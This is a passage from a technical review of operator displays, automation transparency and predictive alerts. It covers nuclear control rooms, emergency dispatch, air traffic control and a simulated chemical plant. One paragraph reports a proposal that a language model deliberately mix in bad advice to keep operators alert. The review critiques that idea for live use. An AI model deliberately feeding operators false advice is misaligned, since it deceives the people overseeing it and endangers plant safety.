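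Burns and colleagues analysed the operators' situation awareness in the same experiment and found a similar pattern. Awareness was better with the ecological displays only when the operators could not rely on procedures. Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, used three measures of awareness with the six crews and found that operators new to the ecological displays had awareness comparable to that of operators using traditional ones. Kwok expected a benefit to come with more training and experience. Both conclusions may be right, since an advantage in half the scenarios can be hard to see in an overall comparison. However, they do not independently support each other, because they come from the same small group of operators.

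The Halden tests were more realistic than most research on operator displays, and the participants were the intended users. However, the finding comes from only six turbine operators and three unfamiliar scenarios, so it needs to be repeated. It supports adding visible balances to operators' existing displays, but not removing procedures or ordinary diagrams, which worked equally well for events that designers had anticipated.

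### When the automation hides the fault

The tank had no automatic control, so a leak changed how fast its level rose. A controller that keeps the level steady would hide this change. Suppose water leaves the tank through the outlet at 9 litres per second, and a controller adjusts the inlet valve to hold the level at 2.00 metres. When a leak of 2 litres per second develops, the controller raises the inflow to 11 litres per second, and the level returns to 2.00 metres. If the inlet valve can supply at most 12 litres per second, the controller can compensate for a leak of up to 3 litres per second. If the leak grows beyond that, the level will fall and the operators will get a low-level alarm, although the system had seemed stable until then.

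A display of the process would show the gap between inflow and outflow. The operators also need to know that the controller is compensating and how much capacity it has left. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a general way to organize such information, called the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. An agent here is a robot or piece of software that pursues a goal on a person's behalf. The model's three levels follow Endsley's levels of perception, comprehension and projection. The table applies the model to the tank, assuming that the leak is growing by 0.1 litres per second every minute.

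| Level of transparency | What the operator should learn | Tank controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing and what it plans to do | Holding the level at 2.00 metres; inlet valve supplying 11 of 12 litres per second |
| 2 | Why it is doing this | Only 9 litres per second are leaving through the outlet; 2 are unaccounted for |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | Inlet valve reaches its limit in about 10 minutes (5 to 20 if the growth of the leak is half or twice as fast) |

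An attentive operator could see from the first level alone that the valve was almost fully open. The second level shows that the reason is abnormal, and the third shows how long the crew has to act. Each level also contains assumptions that the crew can check. For example, the ten-minute estimate holds only if the leak keeps growing at the same rate, and the 2 litres are missing only if the flow meters are right.

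Chen's model is a guide to what a display should contain, but not to how much an operator can take in. A plant has many controllers, and three lines of text for each would make the important one hard to find. A display could show most controllers as small symbols and expand one when it is working unusually hard, although the cutoff for "unusually" would be another threshold that operators need to know.

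Skraaning and Jamieson, who had both worked on the Halden display experiment, later tested automation transparency in nuclear simulators. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2021), they reported that transparency could improve operators' performance, but that the benefit depended on the design. Designers therefore need more specific instructions than "make the automation transparent."

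A display can explain how the automation works or show what it is doing to the plant. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, credits this distinction to Skraaning and Jamieson, who call the two seeing-into and seeing-through transparency. For the tank, seeing into the controller might mean displaying the formula that converts an error in the level into a valve position. Seeing through it would mean displaying the valve position, the flows and the remaining capacity. An engineer adjusting the controller needs the formula, but an operator dealing with a leak needs the flows and would lose time reading the formula.

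Bye, a researcher at the Norwegian institute that runs the Halden work, does not expect AI systems to offer much seeing-into transparency, because their inner workings are a black box. He thinks they might still explain the reasons for their conclusions. Operators should be cautious about such explanations, because a language model can write a convincing reason that had little to do with how it produced its answer. "Probable leak, because 2 litres per second are unaccounted for" is useful mainly because the operator can confirm it by comparing the flows, whereas "Probable leak, based on similar past events" is much harder to check during a disturbance.

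### The dispute over degree of automation

Transparency matters most if automation tends to leave operators unaware of what is happening. Researchers disagree about whether this happens in real plants. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation increased, people did better at routine work, and their workload tended to fall. But their situation awareness got worse, and so did their performance when the automation failed. These harms seemed most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. The icing experiments fit this pattern, since wrong commands did more damage than wrong status information.

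In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off in a full-scale nuclear simulation and did not find it. If they are right, a plant could automate more of its routine work without making its crews worse at handling failures.

Laboratory tasks may exaggerate the harm. A participant with an hour's practice and a single automated aid may have no other way of following the task when the aid fails. Licensed operators have spent years learning how their plant behaves, and they work in crews with alarms, procedures and separate instruments. If the tank's controller failed, a crew could learn about it from several other readings. Automating one task may also give operators more time to watch the rest of the plant, which a single-task experiment cannot show.

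Raising the "degree of automation" may also change less in a nuclear plant than in a laboratory, and so have a smaller effect. In a laboratory, moving from low to high automation can change almost everything the participant does. In a nuclear plant, hundreds of functions are already automatic, so handing one more procedure to a computer leaves most of the operator's work as it was.

A simulator study can also easily miss a real effect, because licensed crews are hard to recruit and samples are therefore small. Suppose that more automation lowers crews' scores by an average of half a standard deviation, where the standard deviation is that of the differences between each crew's two scores. A study of six crews, the number in the Halden display experiment, would detect this at the usual 5% level only about one time in six. Detecting it four times in five would require about 34 crews. If a small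 study doesn't find the trade-off, that is weak evidence that there is none, unless the study can also rule out a loss large enough to matter.

Crews in a simulator also know the researchers have probably planned a fault, so they watch more closely than they might on an ordinary night shift. The sessions last a few days, whereas Bainbridge wrote about skills that fade over years. The 18 laboratory experiments have the same limitation. Bye asks whether operators who have only ever monitored automation could still step in after a long period without doing anything. Neither Onnasch and colleagues' experiments nor a simulator study of experienced crews can answer that question, because experienced crews learned their skills when they had more to do by hand.

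The nuclear result is a good reason not to apply the laboratory figures directly to a control room, but it does not justify assuming that there is no harm. A plant introducing a tool that selects actions could test its own crews on failures of that tool, including cases where it gives wrong advice without warning, and repeat the test after a year of use. If the crews do well the first time and badly the second, the problem is probably lost practice or growing complacency, neither of which would have appeared in the first test.

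### What AI does in nuclear plants in late 2026

Bye's paper, presented in July 2026, distinguishes uses of AI inside the control loop from those outside it. The loop consists of the functions that directly affect the state of the plant in real time, and it includes the operators. Most of the current uses he describes are outside the loop, and their users are mainly engineers and other specialists who have time to check the output.

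Maintenance is the oldest of these uses. The Halden researchers began using early forms of machine learning in the 1990s to check sensor signals and instrument calibration. Many industries, including nuclear, now use machine learning to monitor equipment condition and decide when equipment needs attention. System engineers usually work with these tools, not the operators on shift.

Language models mainly help with documents. Patel (2026) notes in *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* that nuclear plants have accumulated decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance. Finding the relevant passage can take a long time. According to Bye, the industry has used language models quite extensively over the last couple of years to search event reports, sort them into categories and draw lessons from them. He sees no regulatory concern as long as engineers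 use the results offline to look for improvements. He also mentions tools for optimization and new designs, and AI that defends company networks against cyberattacks.

AI advice to operators on shift is at a much earlier stage. Bye discusses AI that could filter alarms during a disturbance, suggest a diagnosis or work through a procedure, but he presents these as possibilities and names no plant where a language model advises operators during live operation. He raises the same questions about operators' trust that earlier researchers asked about automation. He also thinks the field is not ready to use AI in emergency shutdown systems, since the industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital equipment there.

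The difference comes partly from the reliability each job requires. A language model that answers correctly 94% of the time may be very useful to an engineer who reads the source documents before acting. Bye contrasts this with nuclear process control, where acceptable failure rates are closer to one in a million. Machine learning may be easier to accept for a narrow task. He describes a program in the chemical industry that learned to control the level of a tank when a conventional controller could not. Once trained, he says, it worked perfectly. A nuclear plant might be able to use such a program if engineers limited its inputs and outputs, tested it thoroughly for that task and kept separate safety systems in case it failed.

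Bye also suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could deliberately mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert. This might work in training if an instructor revealed the errors afterwards. During live operation, it would give operators false information when they may have only minutes to act, and crews would have good reason to ignore the tool altogether.

A tool installed for paperwork can end up advising operators. Suppose that a plant installs a language model so that engineers can search old event reports, and an operator uses it during a disturbance to ask what caused a similar pattern of alarms in the past. The same software may now affect what the operator does to the plant within minutes. Bye argues that a tool used in this way should meet the same requirements as any other advisory system inside the control loop. The plant would have to test it with operators under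 time pressure or keep it out of the control room.

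## Predictive alerts for rare events in emergency calls and air traffic

Researchers in Copenhagen tested a predictive alert during real emergency calls. When a call involves a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher has to recognize it and talk the caller through chest compressions (CPR). Software analyzed the calls as they happened and alerted dispatchers to suspected arrests. It detected a larger share of arrests than the dispatchers did, but showing them the alerts did not significantly increase the share they recognized.

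### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes software used at a dispatch centre that serves 1.8 million people and handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year. The dispatchers are nurses and paramedics. During a call, the software estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. When the probability passed a preset threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the software as an example of medical AI that gives no reasons for its predictions.

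The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Because the servers were too small, the software processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls. When it flagged an eligible call, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. Dispatchers saw it in 2,581 calls, and the software hid it in another 2,661. The researchers then used the national cardiac arrest registry to remove calls without a confirmed arrest. They also removed some others, such as calls in which someone had already started CPR, which left 654 arrests.

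| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognized | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls with CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), but the alert may still have helped, since the counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Blomberg and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a gain of 10 points. Dispatchers recognized 90.5% of the arrests without seeing the alert, so even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5 points. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without visible alerts, so they may have applied what they learned from the alerts to calls where the software hid them.

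### Why an accurate model changed so little

Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. But the trial compared only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognized 92% of the arrests in those, so the two mostly found the same arrests. If dispatchers had followed every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have recognized 54 more arrests.

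The alerts could also have saved time. Visible alerts appeared on average 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognized the arrest. When the software hid the alert, the gap was 22 seconds, so seeing it seems to have done little to help dispatchers recognize the arrest sooner.

They had some reason to, because 82% of the alerts they saw were false. According to Blomberg and colleagues, following every alert would have added 1,519 emergency ambulance responses, or 28 for each additional arrest recognized. A city might well accept that, since total responses would have risen by only 2.7%. But when an alert would have changed the dispatcher's response, it was correct only about 3.4% of the time (54 of 1,573).

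Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not complying with the alerts, and recommend more training and fewer false alerts. They do not report asking dispatchers why they ignored alerts. Explaining the reason for each alert might have helped, because dispatchers can check an explanation with the caller. For example, if the alert had highlighted the caller's words "he's making a snoring noise", the dispatcher could have asked whether the patient was breathing normally.

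Dispatchers in the trial had no reason to be reassured when no alert appeared, because the software hid about half of its alerts. Once a permanent system shows every alert, dispatchers may start to take the absence of one as a sign that nothing is wrong, as FirstEnergy's operators did.

Later work has not settled whether such alerts help. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that dispatch centres around the world have introduced AI assistance. It attributes better bystander response and survival to these systems combined with phone apps that call nearby volunteers and drones that deliver defibrillators, so the effect of the alerts alone is unclear. Researchers in Singapore have worked on a model that covers many kinds of emergency. Their paper, *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services*, notes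 that details of the Copenhagen software are proprietary. Outside researchers therefore cannot examine its assumptions directly.

### Base rates and positive predictive value

Most alerts can be false even when a model is accurate, because the event is rare. Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of other cases that correctly trigger none. The base rate is how common the event is. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is

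PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 calls are cardiac arrests, and a model has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. It correctly flags 85 arrests, but it also flags 3% of the other 9,900 calls, or 297 false alerts. Only 85 of the 382 alerts, or 22%, are correct. In Copenhagen, the share of correct alerts was lower, at 17.8%, mainly because arrests made up only 0.7% of the calls.

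The table keeps the model the same and changes only the base rate.

| Arrests per 10,000 calls | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 300 | 3% |
| 100 | 85 | 297 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 270 | 76% |

The reliability of an overload alert on a power grid could change in the same way between a calm day and a storm. Grid operators who learned on calm days that the alert is nearly always wrong would then ignore it during a storm, when it would usually be right. The storm may also change the model's sensitivity and specificity, so the true share of correct alerts could be higher or lower than the formula gives.

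A display could show the PPV, for example as "Suspected cardiac arrest: 22 in 100 of these alerts are correct". Dispatchers would then know that false alerts are normal and not a malfunction. They would also know that an arrest is 22 times as likely as in an average call, which is ample reason to ask about breathing again. But a busy dispatcher could use the figure as an excuse to dismiss the alert. Blomberg and colleagues did not test such a display.

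The 22% would also be the same for every alert, like the overall reliability figure that was of little use to pilots with an icing aid. It is too high for the alerts that matter most, those that contradict the dispatcher. A dispatcher who has listened to the caller and does not suspect an arrest already has evidence against one. In Copenhagen, the 3.4% figure describes these alerts better than the 17.8%. A dispatch service could calculate a separate figure for them if it recorded what dispatchers thought before they saw the alert.

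### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the alert threshold detects more arrests and produces more false alerts. Suppose that engineers can choose among three settings for the same 10,000 calls:

| Threshold | Arrests detected | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| Medium | 85 | 297 | 22% |
| Low | 95 | 1,500 | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium detects 25 more arrests and adds 247 false alerts, about 10 for each additional arrest. Lowering it from medium to low detects another 10 arrests and adds 1,203 false alerts, about 120 for each. An engineer who chooses the medium setting therefore treats detecting one more arrest as worth more than 10 false alerts but less than 120, perhaps without having considered the question.

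The dispatch service should make this judgement, since it knows the consequences of a false alert. A false alert takes up a few seconds if dispatchers respond by asking one more question. If they send an ambulance, the harm depends on how many others are free, and may be serious on a busy night. A fixed threshold does not account for these differences. The calculation also assumes that dispatchers keep responding to alerts however many are false, an assumption researchers have examined in air traffic control.

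### False and missed conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers have long used an alert that warns them, typically up to two minutes in advance, when two aircraft are about to come too close. Humm and Abate (2022), in *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*, explain that some versions extend each aircraft's current path in a straight line. These versions therefore raise a false alarm when a descending aircraft is going to level off above another.

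The share of unnecessary alerts can be very high. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between airports and 44% of those near airports were nuisance alerts. They based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored may have counted as a nuisance. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months in one West African system as false.

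People who hear many false alarms may respond slowly to true ones or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for this effect in records of 495 alerts, of which 45% were false (28% to 58%, depending on the centre). Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Their companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), found that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

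The controllers probably coped because they did not need the alert to find most conflicts. They could see both aircraft on radar, and often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. When conflicts were harder to visualize, controllers depended more on the alert but responded to it less often. The finding that they coped may therefore not apply to operators who cannot check an alert, such as a grid operator who sees only an overload symbol. It is also weak evidence about the West African system, where there were only two true alerts in 11 months, so controllers had almost no experience of correct ones.

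An aid can also miss a conflict. Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), gave experienced controllers a conflict-detection aid in a simulation. The experiments addressed proposals to let pilots choose their own course, altitude and speed, which would make conflicts harder to anticipate. The aid improved controllers' performance and reduced their workload when it was reliable, but when it missed a conflict, they were worse at detecting that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

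This does not make an imperfect aid harmful overall. Suppose that controllers detect 95% of conflicts on their own. With an aid, they detect every conflict it points out but only half of those it misses. If the aid detects a share a of all conflicts, the total is

a + 0.5 × (1 − a),

which exceeds 95% only if a is above 90%. An aid that detects 98% of conflicts raises the total to 99%, and one that detects 80% lowers it to 90%. If controllers kept watching as carefully as before, even the weaker aid would raise the total above 95%, unless it missed exactly the conflicts that they would miss.

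### Predicting aborted landings

In a go-around, a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away to try again. The tower controller may have just cleared another aircraft to take off from the same runway, so the two aircraft can climb close together. Pilots concentrate on flying before they report the go-around by radio, and the controller may not see it in cloud. The European research project SafeOPS tried to give controllers advance warning of go-arounds.

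*Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a model that predicts go-arounds at Munich airport. The data covered 227,044 approaches, of which 646 (2.85 per thousand) ended in a go-around. The model used flight and weather data to make predictions at set distances from the runway. The warning times below assume an approach speed of 135 knots and a go-around 0.9 nautical miles from the runway, as in the project's simulation.

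| Distance from runway (nautical miles) | Warning time | Go-arounds predicted | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 136 seconds | 7.8% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 83 seconds | 20.9% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 29 seconds | 34.1% | 88.0% |

Go-arounds are rarer than cardiac arrests were among the Copenhagen calls, yet nearly nine in ten of the model's go-around predictions are correct. However, the model misses most go-arounds. SafeOPS chose this trade-off because controllers wanted exact information and were unsure how to react to a probability. CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* also reports that controllers could accept missed go-arounds if the predictions had 90% confidence.

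Because the model misses so many go-arounds, the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that an aircraft will land. At four nautical miles, it lowers the chance of a go-around only from 2.85 to 2.3 per thousand, since 99.77% of the aircraft predicted to land do so, compared with 99.72% of all aircraft. *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* (Beller, Kurth and colleagues, 2022) warns that controllers must not use the absence of a warning to decide whether to let another aircraft onto the runway. Misses are easy to confuse with false alarms. At one point Humm and Abate write that the tool misses one go-around for every eight it predicts correctly, although their own figures for an earlier version at the same airport give about 28 misses for every eight.

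The prototype display imitated the tower's radar screen. An arriving aircraft's yellow marker turned red when the model predicted a go-around. Controllers helped design the display in a series of workshops. They asked for a visual signal that appeared only above a minimum probability, with content they could customize. SafeOPS's *Risk Framework for AI-based predictions* recommends showing only highly probable go-arounds, giving longer warning, and making the display of causes optional. The first two recommendations conflict with this model, because it predicts very few go-arounds when aircraft are farther from the runway.

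### What controllers did with the predictions

Five controllers then worked through a simulation in which one aircraft was landing and another was about to take off. The researchers scripted the predictions so they could compare correct and false ones. The table gives the outcomes, with the number of instructions and other coordinating actions in brackets.

| Prediction shown | Aircraft attempts a go-around | Aircraft would have landed |
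|---|---|---|
| None | Aircraft too close (6) | Normal landing and take-off (3) |
| At 2 nautical miles | Aircraft too close (6) | Normal landing and take-off (3) |
| At 4 nautical miles | Safe distance (4) | Controller orders an unnecessary go-around (4) |
| At 6 nautical miles | Safe distance, but take-off delayed (5) | Normal landing, but take-off delayed (3) |

At two nautical miles, the controllers had already cleared the other aircraft for take-off, so the warning came too late to change anything. At four, the other aircraft was on the runway but did not yet have clearance. The controllers kept it there and ordered the arriving aircraft to go around. This worked well when the prediction was correct, but when it was false, an aircraft that would have landed had to make another approach. At six nautical miles, the controllers kept the other aircraft off the runway, so it lost a take-off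 slot whether the prediction was right or wrong.

The tactic at four nautical miles would also corrupt the model's record. If the controller orders a go-around because the model predicts one, the log will contain a predicted go-around followed by an actual one, so even a false prediction will look correct. An airport that calculated the PPV from such a log could get nearly 100% for a model that is right 87% of the time, and retraining the model on the log would reinforce its false predictions. The airport would have to record who initiated each go-around, and even then it couldn't know what the pilot would have done without the order.

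Beller and colleagues call the simulation a first step. It included only two aircraft and one set of conditions, and it assumed that controllers would be willing to use the predictions. The researchers did not separately simulate go-arounds that the tool missed, because they assumed a miss would be the same as having no tool. The experiment with the conflict-detection aid gives a reason to doubt that assumption once controllers are used to the tool.

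Controllers might take a long time to get used to the alerts. The 646 go-arounds occurred over almost two years, and at four nautical miles the model would have correctly predicted about 135 of them and raised about 20 false alarms. That is roughly one correct prediction every five days for the whole airport. An individual controller might see only a few a year, too few to learn from experience how reliable the alerts are.

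### Matching the alert to the response

The different thresholds in Copenhagen and Munich make sense given the consequences of errors in each setting. Missing a cardiac arrest can lead to a death, while a false alert usually leads to an extra question or an unnecessary ambulance trip. If the system fails to predict a go-around, a controller who has stayed prepared is in the same position as today, but a false prediction can lead to a landing aircraft being sent around unnecessarily.

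Both alerts were binary. A graded alert could separate borderline cases from almost certain ones. In the invented example with three thresholds, the software could show a red alert above the high threshold and an amber one between the high and medium thresholds:

| Alert | Arrests | False alerts | PPV | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 | 50 | 55% | Send the full response immediately |
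| Amber | 25 | 247 | 9% | Ask again whether the patient is breathing normally |

The alerts are the same 382 as before, but dispatchers no longer have to treat them all alike. This helps only if the amber alert has its own response that takes little effort. Otherwise, dispatchers would probably learn to ignore amber. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) also suggests more research on such likelihood alerts.

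Operators must also be able to recognize a wrong alert. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that people can catch an AI system's errors only if the errors are detectable, the people can identify them, and an effective intervention exists. A dispatcher can test an amber alert by asking the caller one question, but a tower controller often has to act on a go-around prediction before being able to test it. This may be why controllers wanted 90% confidence.

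Controllers could still use a less certain prediction if acting on it caused little disruption. For example, they could tell the arriving pilot in advance which way to turn if the landing fails, and let the approach continue. A false prediction would then lead to one unnecessary radio message instead of an abandoned landing. This would allow a lower alert threshold and catch more go-arounds, but only if controllers had time for the extra messages and did not start treating every aircraft without an alert as certain to land.

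## A simulated chemical plant: faster responses and lower situation awareness

Copenhagen dispatchers who saw an alert did not recognize significantly more cardiac arrests than those who saw none. Software that also recommended what to do had a much larger effect on people in a simulated chemical plant. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 48 volunteers, mostly students. Participants with the recommendations reacted to the first fault in an average of 107 seconds, compared with 276 seconds for those without them, but they scored lower on one of two measures of situation awareness.

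The software calculates probabilities much as NASA's Vista does and contains no language model. Other researchers have since tested language models as support for industrial decisions.

### Three faults at a formaldehyde plant

The simulated plant makes 10,000 kilograms of formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air. It has 80 alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant. A tank holds liquid methanol with nitrogen above it. As a pump draws methanol out, more nitrogen has to flow in, or the pressure falls and the tank may collapse. Each participant dealt with three faults:

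- The automatic control of the nitrogen flow fails, and the operator has to set the flow by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The backup takes two minutes to start, so the operator switches to it and reduces the pump's power in the meantime.
- A cooling fault develops that nobody can fix from the control room. The operator calls a supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment, and has to keep the reactor from overheating until the repair is finished.

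The advice group (25 people) and the other group (23 people) both had an alarm list and on-screen procedures. The advice group also had a suggestion box, which showed the fault, its possible consequences and the steps to take, with exact settings. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider study, in which 92 people tried four sets of displays. Participants trained on the process and procedures for 30 to 45 minutes and faced the faults in the same order, from easiest to hardest.

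### From a pressure forecast to a recommended action

The software's main model is a dynamic influence diagram. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network that also includes the operator's possible decisions and the costs of possible outcomes. A dynamic one repeats the network for successive moments. This one has ten one-minute steps, and the pressure it predicts for each minute is an input for the next.

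Mietkiewicz and colleagues took many of the probabilities from physics. For the tank they used the gas law

P = m × 8,314 × 298 / (28 × V),

where P is the pressure in pascals, m the mass of nitrogen in kilograms and V the volume above the liquid in cubic metres. Suppose that 115.2 kilograms of nitrogen fill 100 cubic metres. The pressure is then about 101,900 pascals, within the range the model treats as safe (101,200 to 102,600). If the nitrogen stops and the pump draws out one cubic metre of methanol, the pressure falls to about 100,900. After a little more than five cubic metres it falls below 96,800, where the model's most dangerous range begins.

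The diagram can't work with exact values, so it divides each quantity into intervals. To find the chance that the pressure ends up in a given interval, the researchers took 25 values from each interval of mass and volume, ran them through the equation and counted the results. The equation involves no chance, so if 80% of the results land in the safe interval, the other 20% reflect the width of the intervals. An operator who saw "20% risk" could not tell whether it reflected that width or doubt about the physics.

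The software recommends the action with the highest expected utility, as in the Vista calculations. Suppose that leaving the faulty automatic control on gives a 3% chance of losing the tank within ten minutes, while setting the flow by hand reduces the chance to 0.1% but costs $2,000 in extra work and nitrogen. Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. If a collapse costs the same, the expected utilities are

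automatic: −0.03 × 1,000,000 = −30,000

manual: −0.001 × 1,000,000 − 2,000 = −3,000,

so the software recommends manual control. If somebody had entered a cost of $50,000, the results would be −1,500 and −2,050, and the software would recommend leaving the faulty control on.

Mistakes in such figures are easy to make. The paper's text describes the 298 in the gas law as degrees Celsius and the 28 as the molecular mass of methanol, although the numbers fit nitrogen at 298 kelvin. It also states that an explosion is inevitable below 96,800 pascals, presumably meaning a collapse. These may be errors only in the writing. If one of them were in the model, an operator who saw only the suggestion box could not find it.

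### A second model for the exact setting

For the first fault, the diagram recommends a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. An operator has to enter one number, so a second program supplies it. This program is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions, receives a score for each result and gradually learns which actions score well. Its score is

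r = −Σᵢ |yᵢ − yᵢ,target|,

the total distance of the process readings from their targets, with a minus sign so that smaller distances score higher. The researchers trained separate networks for different parts of the plant, and the diagram activates the one that suits the fault.

A neural network's reasoning is hard to inspect, so Mietkiewicz and colleagues added a check. The suggestion box shows the network's value if it falls within the diagram's interval, and otherwise shows the interval. For the first fault, the interval was 4 to 7 and the network's value was 5.6, so the box showed 5.6. If the value had been 8, the box would have shown "4 to 7".

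The check prevents a wild value from reaching the operator, but it cannot catch an error that both models share. If the pressure sensor reads low, the diagram may recommend too high an interval and the network may output a value inside it. The check also accepts any value in the interval, so 4.1 and 6.9 both pass. A later paper on the software calls the range a "confidence interval", which is misleading because the range is one of the intervals into which the designers divided the flow and does not measure either model's uncertainty. The box shows a range when the two models disagree, and the operator should be told this.

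### Finding a fault from evidence that conflicts

The software detects faults by looking for readings that rarely occur together. For pieces of evidence ε₁ to εₙ, the conflict measure is

conf(ε) = log [P(ε₁) × … × P(εₙ) / P(ε₁, …, εₙ)].

The numerator is the probability that the readings would occur together if they were unrelated, and the denominator is the probability that they occur together under the model. A positive result means the combination is less likely under the model than it would be if the readings were unrelated, and the software treats this as a conflict.

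Suppose that the nitrogen control is in automatic mode 95% of the time and the flow is low 5% of the time, but that the two occur together only 0.5% of the time, because automatic control normally keeps the flow up. With natural logarithms,

conf = ln (0.95 × 0.05 / 0.005) = ln 9.5 ≈ +2.25.

The software then adds a possible fault to the evidence. If a control fault has a probability of 1%, and the fault, automatic mode and low flow occur together 0.45% of the time, then

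conf = ln (0.95 × 0.05 × 0.01 / 0.0045) ≈ −2.25.

The result is now negative, so the fault explains the conflict. In these invented figures, the fault accounts for 0.45 percentage points of the 0.5%, so the evidence has raised its probability from 1% to 90%. If the probability had risen only to 5%, the measure would be about +0.64, and the software would keep searching.

More than one fault can explain the same readings. When the main nitrogen supply fails, the software first diagnoses a control valve fault, because both faults produce a low flow in automatic mode. When the flow is still low ten seconds later, the software changes its diagnosis and recommends the backup. A faulty flow meter could also show a low flow in automatic mode, and the software would probably misdiagnose it as a control or supply fault, because those are the tank faults that Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe. The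 operator could catch this mistake by checking the tank pressure, which would stay steady if nitrogen were still flowing.

### What the suggestion box left out

An instruction to set the flow to 5.6 depends on assumptions that the box did not display. The table lists each assumption with wording that could reveal it.

| Model assumption | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The diagram distinguishes only intervals | "5.6 m³/h; the main model supports anything from 4 to 7" |
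| Engineers set the costs | "Assumes that losing the tank costs $1 million" |
| Experts set some probabilities | "Fault frequency is an estimate, not taken from plant records" |
| The models cover part of the plant | "Checking: methanol tank, absorber cooling. Not checking: compressor" |
| The operator acts correctly in later steps | "Forecast assumes further adjustments when needed" |

The limited coverage is probably the most dangerous of these. When the software finds no anomaly, it recommends that the operator monitor the plant. It might therefore show the same message during a compressor fault as during normal operation, and the operator could conclude that nothing is wrong.

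The diagram's forecast can also be too reassuring, because it assumes that the operator will respond well to the predicted pressure in each of the ten minutes. Suppose that the pressure is 101,300 pascals and falling by 500 a minute. If nobody acts, it will reach 96,800 in nine minutes. But if the forecast includes a correction in the second minute, the tank looks safe for all ten, even though the operator has not yet done anything.

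Mietkiewicz and colleagues say the software could also display how close the plant is to an alarm, and when an event may happen and how likely it is, but they warn against overwhelming the operator. Five extra lines under every instruction would be too much. The costs and probabilities do not change during a shift, so they can go into training and a reference screen. Coverage and the assumed future actions affect how an operator should read the box at that moment, so they should appear in it.

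### Faster reactions

Mietkiewicz and colleagues analysed response data for 21 people in each group. Reaction time is how long a participant took to switch the relevant control from automatic to manual. Response time is how long the corrective action took, such as moving the nitrogen valve to the right setting.

| Fault and measure | Without advice (seconds) | With advice (seconds) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
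| Nitrogen control: reaction | 276 | 107 | below 0.01 |
| Nitrogen control: response | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply: reaction | 267 | 63 | below 0.01 |
| Nitrogen supply: response | 361 | 155 | below 0.01 |
| Cooling: reaction | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
| Cooling: response | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

The gains in the two tank scenarios are large. For the first fault, however, the advice group's reaction times had a standard deviation of 131 seconds, which was larger than their average, so some people must have reacted much more slowly than others. In the cooling scenario, the hardest of the three, none of the differences was significant.

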